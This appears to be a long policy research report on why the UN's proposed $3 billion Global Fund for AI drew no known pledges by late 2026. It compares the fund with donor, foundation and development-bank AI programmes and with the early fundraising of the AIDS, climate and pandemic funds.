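The summit probably did not endorse the fund. Aishwarya Narayanan, a trade policy analyst, and a co-author named Danish describe the summit's results in detail in *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a policy brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. They do not list the fund among the outcomes, and they discuss Guterres's call separately, as part of the UN's own work.

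By March 2026, 92 countries had signed the New Delhi Declaration. The declaration took note of a charter on wider access to basic AI resources, the outcome closest to the fund's purpose, and of a "Global AI Impact Commons", where countries could find successful uses of AI and copy them. For example, an Indian state with a good advice service for farmers could share its methods with Kenya. This would save Kenya some of the design work, but it would still have to pay for staff, computing power and data in its own languages. The brief mentions no money for either scheme.

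The Declaration does not mention the fund, but this is only weak evidence that governments opposed it. Diplomats usually settle most of a declaration's text before leaders arrive, and Guterres spoke on 19 February, near the end of the summit. Still, he had been asking for $3 billion since January, so a government that wanted to support the fund had some time to propose mentioning it.

No separate statement on the fund from the Indian government was found either, although India hosted the summit where Guterres made his appeal and would have been a natural early supporter.

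### The European Union and other possible donors

European governments mostly wanted stronger international rules for AI. The European Commission and 32 states signed a call by Norway and Finland to control the most advanced models, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News story published by Global Issues. At the Security Council, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write common rules within the UN, as 尚 and 谭 reported. Britain's foreign secretary, Miliband, wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent.

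This was almost the opposite of the American position, but no comment on the fund turned up from the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands or any other large European donor. Germany and Spain had helped pay for the scientific panel, so they were at least willing to support UN research on AI.

French President Emmanuel Macron expressed goals fairly close to the fund's in September, when he told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power, language models and AI industry. He also wanted countries to be able to audit the models they use, so that they would not "depend on a handful of private actors". However, Xinhua's account of the speech, in Global Times, contains no offer to pay for this in poorer regions. In a video message to the Barbados summit, which allAfrica reported, Macron said companies should have to agree to the principles of a separate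 French appeal on AI security before entering a market. This requirement would give governments some power over AI companies without much public spending.

Finland's government described the Barbados summit in similar terms. Its main message was that AI development should be human-centred and well governed, and that the benefits should be shared more evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). Finland had given money to the UN's small Digital Cooperation Fund, but no Finnish pledge to the larger fund was found.

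South Korea announced plans for a global AI hub that might compete with the fund for support. President Lee Jae Myung told the General Assembly that AI would deepen inequality "unless we are properly prepared for it". The hub would bring together international organisations, development banks, companies and universities to work on problems such as climate change, health and food security. Guterres hoped to work with many of the same partners, and a host country can offer them a building, staff and some of its own money.

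### What developing countries asked for

The Group of 77 and China, which negotiates for developing countries at the UN, raised its concerns on 13 January, during the first consultations on the Global Dialogue. It was worried that its members lacked digital infrastructure, internet connections and skills, according to the South Centre brief. It wanted the Dialogue to help countries learn how to build and use AI for their own development, and it wanted governments to remain firmly in charge of the process.

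The fund was meant to provide much of what the group said its members lacked. But the group made its statement about two weeks before Guterres's $3 billion request was first reported, so it was not responding to the request. No later statement by the group on the fund was found.

By September, many developing countries were talking more about rules than about money. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries must not end up as "mere users" of other people's technology, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story. She objected to countries receiving standards they had not properly helped to write. Guterres had made a very similar argument for capacity-building in his 2025 financing report, but Reuters did not report that she asked for a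 fund.

Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the General Assembly debate, asked who designs AI, who benefits from it, who bears the risks and who is accountable for harm. Bangladesh was on the UN's list of least developed countries at the time, so it would have been among the countries most likely to receive money from the fund. Searches found no joint statement on the fund from the least developed countries or the African states.

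Small island states had similar concerns about control. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. When asked at the Barbados summit whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off an AI company's models in an emergency, she said yes, and that this had to be a condition of the sale, allAfrica reported. A country would need trained people to use such a switch sensibly, who could recognise a dangerous failure and knew which hospitals or banks relied on the model.

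Some Pacific islands were already using AI on a small scale. Tonga was introducing AI tools that let people deal with the government in their own language, according to *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026), an Inter Press Service story on Global Issues. In Kiribati, AI that monitors fishing had helped the government recover about $2 million in fines for illegal fishing. Kanni Wignaraja, who runs UNDP's work in Asia and the Pacific, called these "real wins" but said they came "within a system the Pacific did not design". Kiribati's experience suggests that a small country can earn money from AI without a large computing centre, which is a good argument for keeping the first grants modest.

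Narayanan and Danish, writing for themselves rather than the South Centre's member states, made the clearest case for the fund. They argued that developing countries need outside help because data centres are so expensive. Building one in the Asia-Pacific region costs $5 million to $6 million per megawatt at the lower end, according to industry estimates they cited. In Africa, construction can cost 10 to 20 per cent more than the global average, and hot climates often add 15 to 25 per cent to maintenance costs. Narayanan and Danish thought the fund could play "a key role" in meeting these costs.

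Their figures also show how little the fund could build. If 92 countries split $3 billion equally, each would get $32.6 million, enough for roughly six megawatts of data center capacity at the lowest Asia-Pacific prices. That would leave nothing for training or data, and such estimates usually exclude processors. Most of these countries would do better to rent or share computing power.

The governments that stood to gain from the fund did not push harder for it partly because many were new to the subject. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue in July had never taken part in a discussion on AI. They also had no draft to support or amend, because he had not published his recommendations. Some may have worried that donors would move money from health or education to AI. That worry would be reasonable in a country that had just lost a health grant, but the searches for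 this report found no government that raised it.

### The Bridgetown Call to Action

Governments discussed capacity-building mainly as a matter of safety when they met in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society took part, according to a Xinhua report, 谭's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). Mottley argued that a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

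Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had made a similar argument three days earlier. He said many countries cannot test models that companies have developed elsewhere, and are not prepared for incidents such as cyberattacks. According to Global Issues, he cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. This argument may persuade rich governments more than an appeal to fairness would, because an attack that nobody notices in one country can easily spread to others.

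The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, an appeal to public and private funders to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. The call is not binding because the organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. They had expected pledges, but the reports from the summit don't mention any money.

The call does not seem to have named the fund. Xinhua's English and Chinese reports don't mention it, and the UN News story on allAfrica mentions it only as Guterres's own proposal. The call's full text might still contain a reference that the journalists left out.

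Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that perform most of the computation in training and running AI models. Sharing makes sense because a small country may need a lot of computing power for a short time and very little for the rest of the year. Suppose ten Caribbean states each need 100 GPUs for one month a year to adapt models to local languages and health records. If each bought its own, they would need 1,000 GPUs in total, all idle for 11 months a year. They could instead take turns using 100 GPUs, with two months to spare for repairs and emergencies. They would also need only one building, one reliable power supply and one team of engineers.

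The members would have to agree on the order in which they use the chips, which would be hard if several needed them after the same hurricane or cyberattack. A health ministry might also be unwilling, or legally unable, to send patient records to a neighbouring country. The host could cut off the others in a dispute, so the members would need a treaty or at least a firm contract.

A few neighbouring governments could start a regional pool with a modest sum from one donor, without the Global Fund for AI and without waiting for the General Assembly. The fund could later pay for poorer countries to join. But donors who had already paid for a regional pool might see less need for a global fund, especially if the pool was named after them.

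In Bridgetown, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, separate from the fund. The proposed framework would include safety measures and standards, along with support so that "every country can put them into practice". Governments could therefore end up paying for some AI capacity-building as part of safety work, whether or not the fund opens.

### Did aid cuts discourage donors?

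Guterres asked for aid money at a bad time. Aid from the main donor governments fell by 7.1 per cent in real terms in 2024, to about $212 billion, according to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In June 2025 the OECD expected aid to fall by a further 9 to 17 per cent that year. That is a drop of $19 billion to $36 billion, or roughly six to twelve times the fund's $3 billion target. Guterres published his range of $1 billion to $3 billion within days of that forecast.

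Aid cuts are a good explanation for why no government offered several hundred million dollars, because a minister who is closing clinics abroad will find it hard to defend paying into a new AI fund.

Aid cuts do not explain so well why no government seems to have offered anything. If donors paid the $3 billion over four years, they would pay $750 million a year, about 0.35 per cent of the aid they gave in 2024. A government could have promised $1 million as a sign of support, and several had given about that much to the Digital Cooperation Fund. The OECD's figures also leave out China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have money for AI and did not face the same cuts, but no pledge from them turned up either.

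### Did the UN's own cash shortage put them off?

Member states owed a record $1.57 billion in dues to the UN's regular budget at the end of 2025. In January 2026, Guterres warned of a financial collapse just as he began asking for the $3 billion. He was seeking nearly as much for AI as the UN's entire regular budget for 2026, which was about $3.45 billion and covered its core work.

The UN's cash shortage is weak evidence of what Germany, Japan or the United Arab Emirates might do. A donor might reasonably ask whether an organisation that was short of cash and cutting staff could manage such a large new programme, but the UN would keep the fund's money separate from its regular budget and could not use a grant for nurses in Malawi to pay interpreters in New York. The United States, which owed most of the unpaid dues, was an unlikely donor to the fund in any case.

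Donors also kept giving to the UN's other pooled funds during the crisis. Those funds took in 8.5 per cent less in 2025 than in 2024, a slightly smaller fall than the OECD expected in aid as a whole, although the two figures measure slightly different things. If the cash shortage had badly damaged donors' trust in the UN, contributions to its pooled funds would probably have fallen much more.

Governments still made no pledges in the five months after the General Assembly eased the shortage in the UN's regular budget in June 2026 by changing the rule on unspent money. Five months is a short time for a finance ministry, so this is only weak evidence that the shortage wasn't the main obstacle. But a government ready to give would have had no recommendations to study and no account to pay into, which probably held donors back more than the shortage did.

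## Where did companies, foundations and development banks put their money?

Companies, foundations and development banks mostly supported AI programmes that they ran or chose themselves. The Gates Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over two years, the African Development Bank and UNDP were seeking $10 billion for Africa, and 11 companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to American science. No company or foundation appears to have publicly answered Guterres's call for a Global Fund for AI. Some of this money would buy the same things as the fund, but governments in the poorest countries have little control over most of it.

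### Did anyone answer Guterres?

The search for replies consisted of one web search and one news search, which could easily have missed a company blog post welcoming the idea. Guterres had not directly asked companies to pay, so even complete silence would not be a refusal.

Large AI companies had supported a similar aim before. In September 2024, the month the Advisory Body recommended a global fund, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI joined the US government's Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, launched it alongside the UN General Assembly, according to Tech.co's *Tech Giants Join US Government to Close AI Access Gap*. The companies were evidently willing to promise help for other countries when their own government organised it. By 2026 that government was urging countries to build on American technology and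 had little interest in UN schemes, so American companies had less reason to support one publicly.

### Promises around the New Delhi summit

In the last three months of 2025, three American companies announced investments in India that were each far larger than the proposed $3 billion fund. Google planned to spend about $15 billion over five years, mainly on a data centre hub, and Microsoft planned to spend $17.5 billion over four years on cloud services and AI. Amazon planned to spend more than $35 billion by 2030 across all its businesses there, including online shopping. The searches did not cover companies' promises at the summit itself, so some large sums may be missing here.

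The companies will own what they build and expect customers to pay for it. They can reasonably hope to make a profit in India because it has a huge market and plenty of engineers, but they could not expect to in a tier 0 country.

The Gates Foundation and OpenAI made a much smaller promise that was closer to the fund's purpose. On 21 January 2026, they announced Horizon 1000, a $50 million project to improve health care in Africa with AI, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Gates Foundation, OpenAI unveil $50 million ‘Horizon 1000’ initiative*. They hope to reach 1,000 primary care clinics by 2028, beginning in Rwanda, which works out at an average of $50,000 per clinic. The total covers funding, technology and technical support, including OpenAI's services, so the clinics can't spend all of it on nurses, tablets or internet connections.

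The announcement came eight days before UN News first reported Guterres's $3 billion request. It cannot have been a reply to him.

### The Gates Foundation's $1 billion

The largest foundation promise came in September. The Gates Foundation planned to spend "at least US$1 billion" over two years to widen access to AI, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). This averages $500 million a year, two-thirds of what the Global Fund for AI would spend annually if it raised $3 billion and spent it over four years.

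The foundation expected to divide the money as follows, according to 江 (2026), in *盖茨基金会承诺投入10亿美元，推动公平普惠的AI发展与应用*:

| Field | Share | Amount, if the total is $1 billion | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | About 40% | $400 million | AI tutors and better use of teaching tools, in the United States as well as elsewhere |
| Health | About 40% | $400 million | Tools for diagnosis, care of mothers and newborns, faster development of drugs and vaccines |
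| Agriculture | About 10% | $100 million | Advice for small farmers based on their own soil, weather and crops |
| Digital infrastructure | About 10% | $100 million | Data sets for languages that current AI tools handle poorly |

The last row is closest to what Guterres wanted the fund to buy. The other three mainly cover uses of AI, though a good farming tool also needs local data and people who can maintain it. The four shares add up to the whole sum, so none is left for a UN fund.

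Bill Gates justified the spending much as Guterres might have, writing that if the market alone decided, developers would build the most powerful tools first for the people and institutions most able to pay. The foundation also wanted countries and communities to decide how to store their data and who to share it with.

The Gates Foundation kept control of its own money, which will go to partners already working on access to AI. The foundation says it works with governments, public bodies, health workers, teachers and farmers. A health ministry can therefore propose a project or help to shape one, but the foundation decides whether to pay for it.

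The foundation seems to prefer running its own programme, though it does not object in principle to pooling money through the UN. It is the largest donor to the Digital Cooperation Fund, with $2 million, but its new AI programme is 500 times the size of that donation. Guterres would have to persuade it that a committee could spend the money better than its own staff, who already know many of the researchers and ministries involved.

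Aid cuts give the Gates Foundation another reason to fund projects close to its existing work. Mark Suzman, its chief executive, expected the $1 billion to grow but said that greater efficiency from AI could not make up for government cuts to global health funding (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). He was also still pressing the US government to lead on foreign aid (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*).

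### The AI 10 Billion Initiative

The African Development Bank and UNDP launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative at a forum in Nairobi on 9 and 10 February 2026, just over a week before Guterres spoke in New Delhi. They wanted to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035, according to eTrade for all's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026). The plan relies on loans and on equity, where an investor buys part of a company.

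The bank and UNDP did not have the $10 billion. The bank planned a ten-month tour of African countries and major world capitals to seek funding from governments, investors and technology companies, according to Africa Solutions Media Hub (2026).

In October, a UNDP delegation spent three days at the bank's headquarters in Abidjan to move the initiative "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). The two institutions said they would begin with five countries and expand to 20 by the end of 2027. They did not name the first five or announce any committed money. They were still inviting governments, development banks, private investors and philanthropies to join, so the initiative was probably at the preparation stage.

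The work in each country has three stages. First, the partners study where AI could raise productivity. Then they find suitable public and private projects and prepare them for financing. Finally, they bring governments, investors and regional economic bodies together on an investment platform. UNDP's examples include spoken advice for farmers in their own languages, credit tools for market traders, maintenance systems for factories and software that supports clinical decisions.

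If a telephone company wanted to offer the farming service, the partners might first estimate how many farmers would use it and how much more those farmers could grow. They might then help the company write a business plan and negotiate a bank loan. The company would use the loan to pay for the language recordings and computing time, and repay it from subscriptions or a government contract.

If the initiative raised $1 billion a year and divided it equally among 20 countries, each would get $50 million. The UN fund, divided equally among 92 countries, would give each about $8 million. But the UN money would be grants, which don't have to be repaid as loans do. The initiative's money would probably be split very unequally among the 20 countries, because lenders and investors tend to avoid countries in tiers 0 and 1.

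In February the partners hoped to create 40 million jobs, but in October they said the initiative could contribute to 25 million. Even the lower figure works out to only $400 of investment per job, far too little to pay for a job directly. It makes sense only if cheap AI tools spread through the economy and many other people spend money on using them.

UNDP also repeated the bank's estimate that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2035. allAfrica's *La Banque africaine de développement et le PNUD accélèrent l'initiative* (2026), the bank's French-language account, attributes 58 per cent of this potential to farming, trade, manufacturing, finance and health. The estimate covers the spread of AI as a whole, and the $10 billion could account for only part of the gain.

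The initiative could still help countries that are not ready for loans. Its first two stages resemble work that a tier 0 country needs anyway, and the investment platform would serve some of the purposes of the coordination platform Guterres proposed. Much depends on whether the partners choose the five countries where projects are easiest to finance or include some where hardly anyone will lend.

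### How much of the $60 billion African fund is real?

The $60 billion Africa AI Fund is by far the largest fund anyone has proposed to narrow the AI divide. Participants at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali resolved in April 2025 to create it with public, private and philanthropic money. If it reached its target, it would be 20 times the size of the Global Fund for AI.

In July 2025, Guterres expressed doubts about where the money for such funds would come from. The searches did not cover contributions to the African fund since then, so it is unclear what share of its money has a known source.

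More than a year later, in November 2026, former African Development Bank president Akinwumi Adesina proposed a $10 billion Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund as the anchor of a wider $50 billion effort, according to *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (Whitehead, 2026). This fund is separate from the AI 10 Billion Initiative, despite the matching figure. The proposal is weak evidence that the Kigali fund had raised little, because Adesina might have proposed a fund for different technologies even if the Kigali fund was doing well.

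The headline figures for these three schemes add up to $80 billion for African AI, but all three figures are targets, and the money would have to come from many of the same development banks, governments and investors.

### Free computing time and training

Some funders have already delivered help in kind. UNDP opened the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome in June 2025 with the support of the G7, and announced 25 partnerships with companies and African organisations at the launch (UNDP, 2025).

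UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* reports that the hub's first group of 130 African start-ups received cloud services through Microsoft and Amazon, and time on graphics processors in Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. A start-up can use Leonardo without building a data centre, and power cuts at home affect that use only if they interrupt its internet connection.

The start-ups benefit directly. Their governments gain new local companies but no computing time of their own. The arrangement depends on the Italian centre and the cloud companies continuing to offer access. A firm that builds its product on donated cloud services will need paying customers by the time the donation runs out.

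In September 2026, the African Development Bank, UNDP's hub, Google and Apolitical, which runs online courses for civil servants, started free AI training for public officials across Africa, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026). Free online training could reach even a very poor country quickly, and an official who understands the basics is less likely to buy an unsuitable system. But a short course will not produce specialists who can adapt a model or run a computing centre.

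Google may also gain from the training if officials become familiar with its products. That is a good reason to teach them how to compare suppliers, but not for a short-staffed ministry to refuse a free course.

### What do the pledges to American science show?

On 8 October 2026, the US government announced $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits for the Genesis Mission Consortium. The consortium brings companies into the Genesis Mission, a national programme to use AI in science. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the pledges came from 11 companies. The White House presented them alongside other research plans in *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026).

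Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each (Constantin, 2026, *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research*). These pledges total $2 billion, so the other six companies presumably promised the remaining $400 million of the $2.4 billion.

The total is 80 per cent of Guterres's target. It shows that the industry can commit a sum of this size to a public purpose, and that a company can promise hundreds of millions of dollars without expecting direct payment in return. It also weakens the excuse that $3 billion is too much to ask of AI companies.

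The companies had much better reasons to give to the US government, though. In July, the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal money for the Genesis Mission, a programme it leads with over 15 agencies taking part (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Wilkinson reported that scientists who applied for large grants in one $293 million funding round had to find a private partner. Companies took part in more of the first 278 team awards than universities, national laboratories or non-profits did.

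A supplier that gives American scientists free computing time can therefore hope to win US government contracts later and become the standard choice in laboratories. It also earns goodwill from the government that regulates it and decides where it may export its chips. The UN has no comparable contracts or powers, and tier 0 countries are small customers.

Publicity also helped. Constantin reported that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD received the National Medal of Science at the same Washington summit. A UN steering committee would struggle to offer similar publicity.

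The form of the pledges matters even more for the fund. Computing credits are most useful to scientists who already have data, software and a fast connection. They cannot pay a salary in Malawi or a clinic's electricity bill. A $100 credit may also cost the company much less than $100 if its machines would otherwise be idle.

In October, cloud companies were already short of computing power and charging high prices for it, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026). It was unclear how they would reserve capacity for researchers. Constantin pointed out that the companies sell the same machine time to customers at commercial rates. A scientist with credits could wait behind a paying customer, and a health ministry in a small country could wait even longer.

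Companies had already promised the programme a wider mix of support in July. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) valued these promises at more than $800 million and said they included expertise and direct funding as well as credits. This suggests that companies will sometimes give cash to a public programme, although the department did not say how much of the total was cash.

The pledges suggest that companies would be more likely to support Guterres's proposed matching service for in-kind help than the fund itself. A company that had just promised $150 million of computing time to American laboratories might well offer a few million dollars' worth to developing countries. Giving cash to a committee on which it might not have a seat would be a bigger step.

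### Can the poorest governments choose how the money is used?

The Global Fund for AI aims to start with the countries that have the least AI capacity and to leave them in charge of their own projects. The other channels only partly meet these two aims. The searches did not cover spending by country, so the comparison below is based on how each programme works.

| Channel | Where it operates | What a government can decide |
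|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation's AI programme | Worldwide, including the United States | It can propose or join a project, but the foundation chooses what to fund |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | Five African countries, then 20 by the end of 2027 | It can help to choose projects, but needs lenders or investors to finance them |
| AI Hub's computing time | Start-ups in Africa | Very little, because the help goes to companies |
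| Free training for officials | Across Africa | Which of its staff take part |

Three of the four channels operate only in Africa, where many of the poorest countries are, so they don't help Haiti, Afghanistan or Tuvalu. Guterres had calculated that funders might miss 48 vulnerable countries in all.

In November 2026, the African Development Bank warned that Africa was getting only limited benefits from the worldwide boom in AI investment, according to *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns* (Whitehead, 2026). The warning covers the continent as a whole, and the poorest African countries probably received an even smaller share, since investors usually prefer places with more customers and better infrastructure.

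A tier 0 government using these channels would have to combine several of them to build its programme. The imagined country that applied to the fund, for example, wanted support for its nurses' pregnancy software, a national strategy and a small AI centre. The Gates Foundation might pay for the software, because maternal care is one of its priorities. A local start-up could apply to the AI Hub for computing time, and health officials could take the free course. A bank might lend for the centre if the country were among the 20 in the AI 10 Billion Initiative, but the government would have to repay the loan even if the centre earned nothing.

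The strategy and the centre's running costs would be the hardest parts to finance, because each funder could reasonably say that another should pay for them. If the foundation preferred to begin with farming, or the start-up failed, the ministry would have to change its plan. Under Guterres's design, the ministry could request everything in one application, though the committee might still reject it.

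Rwanda shows that a poor, landlocked country can do well under the current arrangement. It has the AI Scaling Hub backed by the Gates Foundation and was the first country chosen for Horizon 1000. But it started with better digital infrastructure than a tier 0 country has. Funders who choose their own partners have more reason to return to a government like Rwanda's than to start with one that has no strategy, few specialists and no record of running such projects.

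## How does the fund's first year compare with those of earlier global funds?

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria had about $1.9 billion in pledges ten months after Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, called for it. The Pandemic Fund had roughly $1 billion at the same point. The Green Climate Fund and the fund for climate loss and damage had no pledges by then, but both opened later. The Global Fund for AI could therefore still open despite having no known pledges after ten months. However, at that point governments were about two months from deciding to create the two climate funds, and no such decision was in sight for the AI fund.

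### The funds at the same age

The Green Climate Fund helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. The loss and damage fund helps them deal with harm they can no longer prevent, such as land lost to the sea. The Pandemic Fund helps countries prepare for disease outbreaks.

| Fund | Public call | Decision to create it | First pledge | Pledges after about ten months | First payment to a country | Share of pledges paid |
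|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS fund | April 2001 | June 2001 (UN endorsement), January 2002 (legal founding) | May 2001 | $1.9 billion | December 2002 | About 96% of the money due by the end of 2004 |
| Green Climate Fund | December 2009 | December 2010 | December 2011 (start-up costs), July 2014 (first large pledge) | None | Later than its first project approvals, in November 2015 | About 79% by 2025 |
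| Pandemic Fund | July 2021 | June 2022 | September 2021 | About $1 billion | Later than its first grant approvals, in July 2023 | Not checked |
| Loss and damage fund | November 2021 | November 2022 | November 2023 | None | Later than its first call for proposals, in November 2025 | Not checked |
| Global Fund for AI | February 2026 | None found | None found | None found | None found | Not applicable |

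Most of the AIDS fund's row comes from its own reports. The $1.9 billion comes from The Scientist's *New global fund open for business*, which covered the fund's first call for proposals in February 2002. I found records of pledges to the Green Climate Fund but not of its early history, and I did not search for the Pandemic Fund or the loss and damage fund. The other dates and sums for these three funds are widely reported, but I have not checked them against the funds' own records.

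By early 2002, the AIDS fund had raised $1.9 billion in ten months, or roughly $3.5 billion in today's money. That is more than the $3 billion Guterres wanted for the whole AI fund.

### When does the clock start?

The AIDS fund's row in the table starts with Annan's speech in Abuja, Nigeria, because it most resembles Guterres's speech in New Delhi. The Pandemic Fund has no such speech, so its row starts with a G20 expert panel's proposal for a fund. The Green Climate Fund's row starts with the Copenhagen Accord, in which a group of governments said the fund should be created. The loss and damage fund's row starts with the Glasgow climate conference, where developing countries formally asked for a finance facility and richer countries refused.

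Other start dates would be reasonable, and some would change the result a great deal. The loss and damage fund took more than 30 years to attract its first pledge if we count from 1991, when small island states asked for an international scheme to cover losses from rising seas. Counting from mid-2014, when it began raising money in earnest, the Green Climate Fund would have about $10 billion after ten months and would easily come first.

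The AI fund compares poorly with earlier funds from almost any starting date. The UN's Advisory Body proposed it in September 2024, much as the G20 panel proposed the Pandemic Fund. Twenty-six months after that proposal, the AI fund had no known pledges, whereas the Pandemic Fund had already approved grants by the same point. The most favorable starting date for the AI fund is the day governments decide to create a fund, because they have not yet decided to create this one.

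### Two funds that had money before they had rules

When Annan called for a global fund in April 2001, the likely donors already wanted something similar. The G8, a group of leading industrialised countries, had agreed in July 2000 that existing institutions could not handle the money needed to fight the three diseases, according to the Global Fund's *Annual Report 2002/2003*. Japan then hosted a meeting of health experts who wanted to explore a new fund. UN agencies and donor governments agreed on a single fund at a meeting in London in April 2001, before Annan spoke.

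The pledges came quickly. In May, President George W. Bush promised $200 million at a White House ceremony with Annan and the president of Nigeria, and Britain and France together pledged more than $300 million. Annan gave his $100,000 prize from the Philadelphia Liberty Medal. The Global Fund (2021) now calls him its first donor, though its early report lists Bush's promise first. The Gates Foundation added $100 million in June. By the end of the G8 summit in July, every member had pledged and the total was above $1.5 billion.

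At that point the fund had no board, host city or legal existence. The United Nations Foundation, a charity, took contributions from the public and tracked governments' pledges. Over the following months, a working group of nearly 45 people from governments, charities, companies and affected communities wrote the rules and chose Geneva as the host city. The trust account for government contributions did not open until May 2002, a year after Bush's promise.

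Given this history, the lack of an account seems a poor excuse for governments that have not pledged to the AI fund. The missing recommendations are a somewhat better excuse. In 2001 a finance minister could picture what the money would buy, such as medicines and mosquito nets, without waiting for a UN plan, but "minimum irreducible AI capacity" is much harder to picture.

The Pandemic Fund followed a similar path. The United States offered $250 million two months after the G20 panel's report and raised this to $450 million in May 2022, when the European Commission pledged about the same amount. The World Bank's board approved the fund the next month. The bank was an obvious host from early on, so donors didn't have to argue about where to put the money.

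### Two funds that had rules before they had money

Governments created the climate funds in the opposite order. They agreed to set up the Green Climate Fund in Cancún in December 2010, approved its basic rules a year later and chose the South Korean city of Songdo as its home in 2012. The first large pledge, €750 million from Germany, came only in July 2014. Donors pledged most of the first $10 billion at a conference in Berlin that November, almost five years after the Copenhagen climate summit.

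Governments agreed in Egypt in November 2022 to create the loss and damage fund. They settled its main rules in Dubai a year later, with the World Bank as interim host. Germany and the United Arab Emirates, which hosted the Dubai conference, each pledged $100 million the same day.

Climate funds can survive a long wait better than most proposals because richer countries accepted a duty to help pay when they joined the UN climate convention. Negotiators meet every year to argue about whether those countries have done so, which means a government that ignores a climate fund one year will face questions about it the next. No treaty creates a similar duty to pay for AI capacity.

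### Which of these things did the AI fund have?

By early December 2026, the Global Fund for AI had no known founding decision, large donor or host.

A founding decision would help the AI fund, but the AIDS fund and the Pandemic Fund raised a lot of money without one. The closest the AI fund came was in December 2025, when the General Assembly referred to it in neutral terms. In June 2001, by contrast, member states promised to support "the establishment, on an urgent basis" of a global fund for AIDS and health, two months after Annan asked for it.

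The lack of a lead donor is probably the biggest problem. In all four earlier cases, a government opened the serious fundraising with a pledge of at least $100 million, which made the fund credible and gave other donors a benchmark. The United States did this for two of the four funds and had paid 32.5 per cent of the money the AIDS fund received by the end of 2004. Germany did it for one climate fund and shared the role in the other. The AI fund had no known backing from either country.

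Having a host seems to matter least. The AIDS fund had none for months, and choosing one for the Green Climate Fund did not immediately bring in any large pledges.

The evidence on whether emergencies help new funds raise money is mixed. AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria were killing about six million people a year in 2001, and more than 90 per cent of those who needed the new HIV medicines could not afford them. Covid-19 had shut down much of the world when the G20 panel proposed a pandemic fund. But the Green Climate Fund initially raised more than either the AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria fund or the pandemic fund, for a problem that had been building for decades. Governments treated AI safety as urgent in 2026, but few described the shortage of computing power in poor countries as an emergency.

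Annan, the AIDS fund's best-known supporter, also had more time in office to promote it. He won a second term in June 2001 and served until the end of 2006. He was still asking heads of state for money in 2003, alongside President Jacques Chirac of France. Guterres had little more than ten months left in his term when he spoke in New Delhi.

Guterres also did not set a date for donors to announce pledges. The Global Fund's *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026) describes a recent experiment in which the AIDS fund collected pledges gradually instead of all at one summit. The update found that this approach can work, but only with a clear end point, because donors may otherwise put off decisions. In New Delhi, Guterres could have named a date and place for pledging, even without a host for the fund.

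### How much of the promised money arrived?

In the AIDS fund's early years, donors paid almost everything they had promised. The fund received $956 million in 2001 and 2002, against pledges of $947.5 million for those years, according to Development Initiatives' *Fund Profiles* (2005). *A Technical Note on Financial Management of the Global Fund* (Greene 2005) reports that the fund had received $3.33 billion by the end of 2004, and that only $132 million was overdue. Italy owed nearly all of the overdue money. The $3.33 billion includes promissory notes from one donor, which are written promises that the fund can exchange for cash later.

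The share of pledges paid depends on which pledges are counted. Clare Short, Britain's development minister, told Parliament in January 2003 that donors had pledged $2.157 billion in total and paid $855.9 million, or 40 per cent, by the end of 2002 (Hansard, 2003). Much of the rest was pledged for later years and was not yet due.

Donors to the AIDS fund have been slower to pay in recent years. By March 2026, the fund had received 86 per cent of the pledges from its seventh fundraising round in cash, compared with 92 and 95 per cent at the same stage of the previous two rounds. The fund calculates this from "adjusted" pledges, so the figure may leave out some pledged money that donors have withdrawn.

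Such adjustments can hide a large shortfall, as the Green Climate Fund's record shows. Its *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2026) lists $9.32 billion announced in the first round and $9.31 billion confirmed, but donors originally announced about $10.3 billion. The missing $1 billion matches the part of its first pledge that the United States never paid, so the fund has most likely removed that amount from the total.

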